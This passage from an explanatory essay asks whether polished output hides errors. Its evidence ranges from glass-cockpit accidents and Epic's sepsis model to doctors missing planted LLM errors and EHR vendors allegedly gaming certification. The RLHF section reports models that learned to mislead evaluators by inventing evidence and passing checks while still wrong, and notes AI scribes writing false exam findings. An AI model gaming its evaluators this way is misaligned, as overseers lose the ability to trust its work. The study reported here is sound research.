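| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

The hourly rates come from Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?* and the accident counts from Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*. Trescott reverses the two total rates, but they are almost equal. The fatal accident rate was about 2.4 times as high with glass cockpits. But that ratio is based on few accidents, and AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) repeats the NTSB's caution that the fatal rates have a large margin of error.

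Flight schools used the conventional airplanes more than the glass-cockpit ones. The conventional airplanes flew more hours a year but on shorter trips. Trescott gives an average trip of 25 miles for conventional airplanes and 96 miles for glass-cockpit ones, figures that apparently come from the accident flights. Student pilots often have accidents while taking off or landing, at speeds low enough that people usually survive. Glass-cockpit airplanes spent more time in cloud or poor visibility, where pilots must fly by their instruments and accidents are much more often fatal.

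The pilots also differed, in ways that should have favoured glass airplanes. Those who had accidents in glass airplanes were older, had more flying hours and were more likely to hold an instrument rating, the qualification for flying in cloud. But the records did not distinguish between types of cockpit, so a pilot with hundreds of hours in a model might have been new to its screens.

Instruction can't explain the whole gap. AeroSafety World reports that the fatal rates on instructional flights were equally low for both groups, but the rate on personal and business flights was higher with glass cockpits. But that category is broad. It includes short flights on clear afternoons and long flights through cloud at night, in both modest airplanes and very fast ones.

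At the Board's public meeting, member Robert Sumwalt asked whether the aircraft or the mission had caused the difference. A staff member replied that he "couldn't say for sure".

The Board attributed this to poor training and the complexity of glass cockpits. Glass cockpits differ from one another in how they work and how they fail, and the Federal Aviation Administration's written tests for pilots did not cover them. In a 2007 accident in New Mexico, something blocked the tube that senses airspeed. In a conventional cockpit this would have disabled one dial, but the glass display lost airspeed, altitude and rate of climb together. It indicated that a computer had failed, but not why or whether the pilot could fix the problem in the air.

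This explanation is plausible, but it comes from individual accidents and a review of training, and the statistics do not test it. It also has little to do with polish. The display in New Mexico openly reported a failure, but the pilot had no way to tell what the report meant.

### Comparing like with like

A follow-up study, *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft* (Kenny, 2012), found that differences between aircraft models confound comparisons of glass and conventional cockpits. Kenny, of the Air Safety Institute, part of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), noted that glass cockpits arrived at almost the same time as some new, fast designs from Cirrus and Columbia. According to AOPA, a simple comparison puts most of the small Cessnas and Pipers in the conventional group and almost all the powerful Cirrus SR22s in the glass group.

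Kenny tracked more than 20,000 airplanes built from 1996 to 2010 and sorted them by type before comparing cockpits. He had no flight hours for each model, so he counted *aircraft-years*, where one aircraft-year is one airplane in service for one year. The rates below are calculated from his counts for accidents between 2001 and 2010 and exclude Diamond, a manufacturer with too few accidents to analyse.

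| Type of airplane | Cockpit | Aircraft-years | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna 172 and Piper PA-28, often used for training | Conventional | 34,540 | 31 | 0.9 |
| | Glass | 6,750 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Other established designs, mostly 200 horsepower or more | Conventional | 50,310 | 60 | 1.2 |
| | Glass | 16,040 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Cirrus and Columbia | Conventional | 3,110 | 6 | 1.9 |
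| | Glass | 23,850 | 43 | 1.8 |
| All three types | Conventional | 87,960 | 97 | 1.1 |
| | Glass | 46,640 | 59 | 1.3 |

Airplanes with glass cockpits had a higher fatal rate overall than those with conventional cockpits, but a lower one within every airplane type. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happened because Cirrus and Columbia airplanes, which had the highest fatal rates with either cockpit, made up 51% of the glass aircraft-years and less than 4% of the conventional ones. With the same mix of types as the conventional fleet, the glass fleet would have had a fatal rate of about 0.7 instead of 1.3.

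That doesn't prove that glass cockpits saved lives. The glass versions of the established designs had only 16 fatal accidents in total, and Kenny considered the apparent benefit uncertain. Rates per aircraft-year may also make glass cockpits look safer than they are, since the NTSB found that airplanes with them flew fewer hours a year. Some airplanes that Kenny counted as conventional probably had screens added later.

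Something other than the screens seems to have made the new designs more dangerous. Pilots stalled the airplane in 14 of the 43 fatal accidents in glass-cockpit Cirrus and Columbia models, a much larger share than in comparable older designs. More than half of the 43 accidents happened in clear daylight, so bad weather can't be the main explanation.

Another possible answer to Sumwalt's question is that glass cockpits led pilots to make different trips. In a statement quoted by Aviation Safety magazine, the manufacturers' association objected that the NTSB had not compared airplanes in similar operations, but it also said that glass cockpits had stimulated longer flights. A pilot who would cancel a trip through cloud with only dials might go with a moving map. If the screens led to longer trips in this way, adjusting for trip length would remove part of their real effect. Accident rates can't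 show how often this happened, or how often people bought glass airplanes for trips they already planned to make.

In Kenny's study, glass-cockpit airplanes did worse than conventional ones only in takeoff and landing accidents. Their rate was higher within each of the three airplane types, by about 12% for small trainers and 23% for other established designs. The difference was much larger for Cirrus and Columbia, but their conventional versions had only three such accidents. The NTSB, by contrast, had found more of these accidents among conventional airplanes, which were used to train more students.

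This is surprising because pilots get most of their information from outside the cockpit during takeoff and landing. AVweb's *No Safety Advantage To Glass Panels* lists several possible reasons from the study. Pilots might have been new to the screens, they might have found speed and altitude harder to read from a moving strip than from a needle, or they might have stared at the panel instead of looking outside. The last would be attentional tunneling, but the data could not distinguish it from the other explanations.

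The fatal accident rate for general aviation, which is roughly all civil flying except the airlines, fell to a record low of 0.65 per 100,000 hours in 2023, according to General Aviation News' *Children of the Magenta Line* (2026). Glass cockpits were common by then, but so were GPS, autopilots and tablet computers with flight charts. The rate is not broken down by cockpit type, so it doesn't show whether glass cockpits contributed to the decline.

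The 2010 result is therefore poor evidence that modern-looking screens cause fatal accidents, though it is better evidence that they did not bring the large, obvious gain in safety that the NTSB had expected. Even a perfectly matched comparison could not have isolated the effect of the screens' appearance, because glass cockpits also brought new functions, layouts and ways of failing.

### Epic's sepsis warnings

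Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to detect sepsis early. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a sepsis warning model in 2018. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, updates it every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when it passes a threshold.

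Hundreds of US hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis prediction model when Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They applied the model to 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Their main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than the performance Epic had reported.

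The results look even worse when counted by patient. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, or 67%, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It also produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients, and only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of such tools, reports a higher figure of about 109 alerts per true case, presumably because it counts repeated alerts for the same patient.

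A missed case would have been a silent failure, because the patient's record would have had no alert. The absence of an alert was only weak evidence against sepsis, since patients without one still had about a 5% chance of it, compared with 7% for patients in general. A doctor who took the missing alert as reassurance would have made an error of omission, but the study did not measure whether any did. The study found that the model added little to doctors' own judgment. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the finding that the model identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom a clinician had missed.

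Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Wong's came from how each defined sepsis. Wong's team used criteria from two US health agencies, while Epic's definition was based on billing codes and treatment. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across independent tests of the first version of Epic's model.

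Another problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the score could rise because a doctor had already noticed the danger. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Kamran and colleagues in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began. In that period, when a warning would have been most useful, the model was slightly worse than guessing.

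Some evidence favours the model. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one hospital introduced alerts based on the model. But the study compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to identify them. Staff looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment did not improve.

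### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It can learn from each hospital's own past patients, and Epic designed it to deal with earlier criticisms. Independent studies agree that it is better:

- In one emergency department, Currey and Tarabichi (2025) found an AUC of 0.90, against 0.77 for the first version. Dutta and colleagues report this result.
- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84.
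- Dutta's team tested the new version on 198,494 visits at a fifth health system and found AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis.

False alarms remain common. When Wong and colleagues (2026) set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis, though that was about twice the old model's share. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

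The new scores are also unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and the published accuracy does not measure how well the model works for them.

Dutta and colleagues had the model score real patients for almost six months without showing doctors the scores, so the alerts could not influence treatment or the diagnoses that the researchers used to judge them. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. About one in nine flagged visits involved sepsis.

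They also checked whether the new model still depended on doctors' suspicions. Its AUC barely changed when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors also use when they suspect sepsis. The new model therefore seems to depend on treatment much less than the old one did, but perhaps still to some extent.

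Epic's own figures held up better this time. It had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, according to Wong and colleagues, and most independent results were similar or higher. But hospitals had again adopted the model widely before a large validation was published. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and the study that Wong and colleagues describe as its first large multicentre validation appeared in February 2026. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

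A product can come into wide use before anyone independent has checked it, and users can't tell from the product whether it would pass. The studies do not show that polish contributed to this. None of them examined how the alerts looked or why hospitals chose the model, and some hospitals may have adopted it simply because it came from the supplier of their record system. The two 2026 studies also do not show whether the better version saves lives, since neither measured its effect on patients.

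### Finished work from Claude

The field data most closely related to polish come from conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026), published in February 2026, recorded which of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact, appeared in each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an *artifact*, meaning a piece of work such as code, a document or an interactive tool.

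| What users did | Artifact conversations compared with others, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |

Users who wanted an artifact gave more direction but showed fewer signs of checking the result. The three drops were modest. For example, the share of conversations in which a user pointed out missing context was about five percentage points lower. Each gap has a margin of error of about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the two larger gaps, but the smallest is close to that margin.

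Anthropic used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4, instead of human readers to answer a yes-or-no question about each behaviour in each conversation. The results were stable from day to day and across six languages, but a classifier that repeated the same mistakes would also give stable results. Anthropic does not report how often the model's answers matched those of human readers. If the model was more likely to miss a brief question amid pages of code, that could explain part of the gap.

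Anthropic acknowledges that artifacts differ from other answers in more than polish. Someone designing a web page may have few facts to check, while someone asking about a medicine has good reason to question the answer. Users may also have checked the answer elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Testing a program is usually a better check than asking Claude to explain it, but it would leave no trace in the conversation, so a programmer who tested the code thoroughly could look less careful in these data than someone who only asked "Are you sure?"

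The extra direction might explain some of the largest drop. A user who begins with a clear goal, a format and examples has already supplied much of the context, so less of it may be missing later. But users who refined Claude's work over several turns were generally much more likely to question its reasoning. Artifact conversations included more refinement, so they might be expected to include more of this questioning, but they included less. This makes the drop harder to dismiss, although refinement also includes minor requests, such as asking for a bigger button.

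Anthropic studied its own product, with its own model as the judge, using private conversations that outside researchers can't easily re-examine. The drop in checking doesn't obviously serve the company's interests, since it might have preferred to find that users were careful. Anthropic also disclosed most of the study's limits, including that the findings are correlations and that the users were probably early adopters.

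Its advice to users includes the claim that "polished outputs coincide with lower rates of critical evaluation", which goes further than the evidence. The classifiers recorded whether a conversation contained an artifact, but not whether the artifact looked polished. A rough ten-line script and a carefully formatted report both counted. Anthropic also did not measure whether the artifacts contained errors, so the study can't show that users missed any.

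## Trials of AI decision aids that write fluently

Anthropic's study of Claude could not show whether users missed errors, but trials with planted errors can. The trials below mostly tested doctors, and most of the advice came from *large language models* (LLMs), the programs behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT.

An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting which words should come next. It learns from so much human writing that it can phrase a false statement as well as a true one. This weakens some clues that readers have long relied on. A student who doesn't understand a topic tends to write vaguely about it or misuse its terms, but an LLM's false statements seldom show these signs.

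In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe testing three commercial *AI scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Two of the three wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations by turning the patient's history into examination findings. These findings would look normal in any note, so a reader who didn't know the consultation was by phone could not tell that they were false.

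Fluency may still help someone choose between programs, since a model that writes badly is probably less accurate too. It helps much less in telling one model's right answers from its wrong ones, which a doctor has to do once the hospital has bought a program.

### Doctors editing drafted replies

Some US health systems use an LLM to draft replies to messages that patients send their doctors online. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors do this. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that they gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians edited the drafts as if to send them, and the researchers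 checked whether the errors remained.

On average, physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one corrected all four. With errors in 4 of 18 drafts, about one message in seven would reach its patient with an error at that rate. The researchers chose how many drafts had errors, though, and real drafts may be better or worse.

Physicians edited some of the faulty drafts without fixing the error. They failed to fix about two-thirds of the drafts but, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, sent only 35% to 45% entirely unedited. A hospital that counted edits as proof of checking would therefore overestimate how carefully its doctors read.

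Ninety per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe and 70% that they were accurate. The test doesn't show whether fluent writing led to these ratings, because it varied only whether a draft was correct, not how well it was written. The physicians might have missed as many errors in replies that a colleague had drafted in a hurry. The published summaries also don't show whether the physicians who trusted the drafts most missed the most errors.

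In ordinary work, doctors may not use most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined computer logs from a New York health system, where 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Errors in unused drafts are much less likely to reach patients. But use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the model, so exposure to errors can grow as the drafts improve.

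Careful checking also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. One of them said that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". If editing does take longer, a busy doctor has to choose between checking a draft properly and saving the time it was meant to save.

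### Flawed advice about a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using LLMs, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the others, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

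| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so they probably understate how much the flawed advice lowered accuracy in the other three. If the second group did as well as the first on the sound cases, it chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the flawed ones. Physicians who got a flawed case right either rejected the advice or never looked at it.

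The trial was small, and its results were reported in a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Like Biro's test, it varied the correctness of the advice but not its polish, since both groups could read recommendations in ChatGPT's style.

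Doctors can follow wrong advice just as readily when it contains no prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. A supposed AI product suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

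| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Accuracy fell by 37 to 60 points, more than the drop of about 29 points implied for the flawed cases in Qazi's trial. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, and Qazi's physicians did not have to look at the advice. Still, the radiologists were shown only a category, so strong automation bias doesn't require fluent writing. The same review calls it plausible that LLMs worsen the bias by sounding overconfident, but found no study that tested this directly.

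Doctors don't always follow an LLM, even when they should. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model performed well on its own. If the physicians had adopted its answers, their scores should have risen.

A trial in real clinics also found no sign of wholesale copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes from physicians whose patients had used a chatbot called PreA with notes from physicians whose patients had not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ detectably either. This is some evidence that fluent text doesn't automatically determine what a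 doctor thinks. But nobody planted errors in PreA's reports, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have caught them.

### Errors in clinical notes

Mistakes by AI scribes can have greater consequences because other clinicians will later rely on the note. But scribes can also save time. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites a study of five academic health centres in which doctors in training who adopted a scribe saved 94 minutes of record-keeping per eight hours of scheduled time.

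Fox and colleagues put three commercial AI scribes through the same 142 simulated consultations and verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. Excluding invented identity details and dates, which a real patient record would have supplied, lowered the figure to 24.8%. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Fox's employer, Composo, runs AI evaluation systems, so the team has an interest in showing that such notes need evaluating, but they have released their benchmark and findings for others to examine.

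Many of the errors are omissions, which made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite. An omission can leave no sign in the text. A note that leaves out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin reads as smoothly as one that includes it, and the next doctor may assume that the patient has no such allergy.

It is unclear whether people catch fewer omissions than other errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. But Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in Biro's test caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. With only four faulty drafts, that test could easily have missed a difference.

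Most studies of AI scribes record errors without measuring how many their users miss. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and evaluated 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of those notes and invented content in 11.5%, and rated most errors as mild to moderate. The pilot could count only the errors that the physicians noticed, so the share they missed is unknown.

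A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) on the same pilot argues that people are tempted to stop checking a tool that is almost always right. It points out that 94.7% of the notes had no serious errors and that physicians signed nearly 15% without any edits. The commentary may be right, but the 15% doesn't measure carelessness, because a physician who carefully reads a correct note also has no reason to edit it.

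Some studies plant errors to test the AI scribe rather than its user. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers scripted 20 interpreter errors into five simulated Spanish–English consultations and checked which ones ended up in the notes. Raka and colleagues write that no study has measured whether doctors in training catch errors in the notes they sign. They worry that doctors may quickly accept a fluent note, whereas writing one from scratch forces them to think the case through. They draw on general research into reasoning and automation bias.

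AI notes look better than human ones in some comparisons but not in others. Raka and colleagues cite comparisons in which AI notes scored higher than physicians' notes for thoroughness and organisation but lower for accuracy and consistency, which would be dangerous if readers judged accuracy by tidiness. But a newer comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note takers on five standardized cases found that the AI notes were worse overall (HealthDay, *acp lower quality scores seen for ai versus human generated visit notes*, 2026). According to The Hospitalist, raters scored them lower on all ten measures, and the gap in organisation was among the largest.

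Older dictation software offers a rough comparison. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, far better than Biro's physicians managed. This gap is consistent with fluency hiding errors, since a misheard word often produces nonsense that readers notice, while an LLM's mistakes usually make sense. But the reviewers, procedures and kinds of error also differed between the studies, and any of these could account for much of the gap.

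### Changing the explanation

Some experimenters have changed how an answer is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) showed people questions with an LLM's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which users do not normally see.

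The model's confidence matched its accuracy much better than people's estimates did. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the model's accuracy. They often gave high estimates for answers with low model confidence, which the standard explanation did not convey.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. This is direct evidence for the first step of the claim about polish, that changing the surface can raise judged quality.

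When the explanations expressed doubt or certainty in line with the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to its real accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedging can have this effect only if it matches the model's actual uncertainty. Adding "I'm not sure" to every answer might lower trust in all of them, but it would not help anyone find the wrong ones. Because participants were estimating accuracy, the experiment doesn't show how carefully they would have checked an answer before acting on it.

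More text can sometimes help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists diagnosed cases with an LLM's help in one of three formats: a bare diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who received the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring about 12 percentage points higher than those with no LLM and about 7 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis.

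The two results are compatible. A radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the image and notice where they disagree. Someone answering a general-knowledge question usually has nothing to compare a long explanation with, so its length can impress them but not help them check it. If this accounts for the difference, the effect of an explanation depends more on whether readers can test its claims than on its length or polish.

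A more recent trial added a warning beside the advice without changing the advice itself. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model, and again planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. Three other LLMs supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

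The traffic light gave physicians information as well as a colour, because it marked which recommendations other models had rated as doubtful. The trial can't show whether the colour mattered or whether the number alone would have worked as well. Since both groups received the same recommendations, the trial does suggest that people who read fluent advice from a 2025 model could still check it better.

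In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had an LLM write deliberately flawed answers, some with factual errors and others that were too short or ungrammatical. Crowd workers, experts and other LLMs rated the answers with factual errors more favourably than the short or ungrammatical ones. The judges may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them but minded bad grammar more. In either case, a developer who used such ratings to improve a model would prioritise grammar over accuracy.

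### Training on approval

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their judgments, and the developer adjusts the model to raise its predicted scores. This makes models more helpful and polite. But raters can reward only what looks right to them, so training may also make wrong answers more likely to be accepted.

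Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used ordinary training methods and did not try to make a model deceptive. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, and compared answers from before and after RLHF. The model answered questions about a long text in one task and wrote short programs in the other.

After training, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. Although the evaluators knew that their job was to find errors, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

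Polish alone does not explain how the models did this. On the reading questions, they selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. Their programs became less readable, which most people would call less polished. The programs also contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and passed all the evaluators' tests while still being partly wrong. So training a model on people's approval can lead it to make errors that their checks miss, and polished output is only one way this can happen.

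The evaluators had little time and might have caught more with an hour and better tools, but real users are often in a hurry too. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that can detect models deliberately trained to mislead, and found it did not work on models that had become misleading by accident.

Public rankings provide larger but weaker evidence. On Chatbot Arena, a website then run by the research group LMSYS, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and voted for the better answer. Some models ranked surprisingly high or low, so LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment called *style control*. It fits this equation to the votes:

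chance that A beats B = σ(a − b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄)

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models. The *d* terms are the differences between their answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and each *w* is how much the corresponding difference sways voters. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and a total of zero gives 50%. A computer finds the strengths and weights that together best fit all the votes.

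Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A's longer answer adds 0.25 (an invented number) to the total. A would then win about 56% of the votes. An ordinary ranking would rate A as the better model, but style control attributes the extra votes to length.

When LMSYS made the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. This is good evidence that style is associated with votes, but it doesn't prove that voters were fooled. An answer may be longer because it explains more, in which case the adjustment removes some genuine quality. People can also vote for the answer they prefer without believing every word of it.

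In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and added emoji counts and emotional tone to the equation used to adjust the ranking. Arena's *sentiment control* page warns that this analysis, like the one for length, is observational, and that a cheerful tone may simply be more common in good answers.

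Developers increasingly save money by having one LLM rate another. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) reports that these LLM judges shared the human weakness for style, favouring it over factual accuracy. Their ratings did not correlate with more concrete measures of safety, knowledge and ability to follow instructions.

Fox and colleagues found in 2026 that LLM judges were worse at detecting missing facts in consultation notes than added or altered ones. They gave the judges the transcript of a consultation and pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The judges ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Ties counted as half, and guessing would score 50%. Asking each judge eight times or rewriting its instructions made little difference to how well it could tell the notes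 apart.

Making the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better. One version flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones, so it still missed most omissions. The exact figures may not last, because most of the weaker results came from judges that could not reason before answering, and a judge from another model family did somewhat better. Until judges improve, a scribe trained on such ratings might lose few points for leaving out a drug allergy, although Fox and colleagues did not test this by training one.

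## Why demonstrations and certification tests can miss defects

Wen and colleagues' language models got better at passing their evaluators' checks without getting better at their tasks. The US government has alleged that two makers of medical record software did something similar on purpose to pass official tests. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The blood-testing firm Theranos gave investors demonstrations in which the machine in front of them was not testing their blood. Juries convicted its two leaders of fraud.

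### Sixteen drug codes

From 2011, the US government paid doctors to use certified electronic health records. To get a product certified, its developer declared that it met every requirement and then took it through test scripts that developers could read in advance.

One requirement was that prescriptions carry codes from RxNorm, a standard vocabulary with a separate code for each drug, formulation and dose, so that a pharmacy's computer can tell exactly what the doctor ordered. The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* alleges that eClinicalWorks, a company with more than 850,000 users, found that the test scripts called for only sixteen drugs and typed those sixteen codes into its test software instead of programming it to look up any code in the full database. The product passed in July 2013. It passed again in May 2015, when the certifying body retested it with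 the same sixteen drugs, although it still did not send RxNorm codes in real use.

A list of sixteen drug codes and a complete database give the same answers about those sixteen drugs, so the testers could not have told them apart by watching the screen. Asking about a seventeenth drug would probably have exposed the difference.

The missing function could have affected patients. The software used other drug codes instead of RxNorm, and according to the complaint, a business partner warned the company in 2014 and 2015 that some codes did not match the drug descriptions sent with them. In a March 2016 advisory, the company said that such a mismatch could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug or strength. Another fault removed a custom drug's code when its strength was changed, and the check for dangerous drug interactions then did not run. The doctor would see no warning, just as with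 a safe prescription. The complaint does not identify any patient injured by these faults.

In 2017, the company and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims* calls the claims "allegations only" and notes that nobody had determined liability. The company said it had fully cooperated with the investigation, which it said centred on technical certification requirements, according to Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*. One allegation has firmer support, because the complaint reports that eClinicalWorks itself told the government in December 2016 that it had not sent RxNorm codes with prescriptions before August of that year. If so, the certified product lacked a required function, whatever the reason for the sixteen codes.

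### An add-on built for the test

The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023) alleges that NextGen Healthcare, in a hurry to obtain certification before its competitors, built some required functions into a temporary version of a separate add-on. The company allegedly used the add-on during testing in early 2013 and left it off the form for listing additional software used in the test. The health record system it released that autumn allegedly lacked some functions that the testers had seen, such as recording vital signs and calculating body mass index.

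The complaint quotes employees who called the approach "smoke & mirrors" and a manager who wrote, "It was always hacked to pass." Government lawyers chose these remarks to support their case. The company's leaders had argued that they could use the add-on because they were submitting only the record system for certification. NextGen did not keep the temporary version, so the government could not establish exactly what that version did during the test. The government's claim that the add-on could perform only the scripted tasks is therefore partly an inference.

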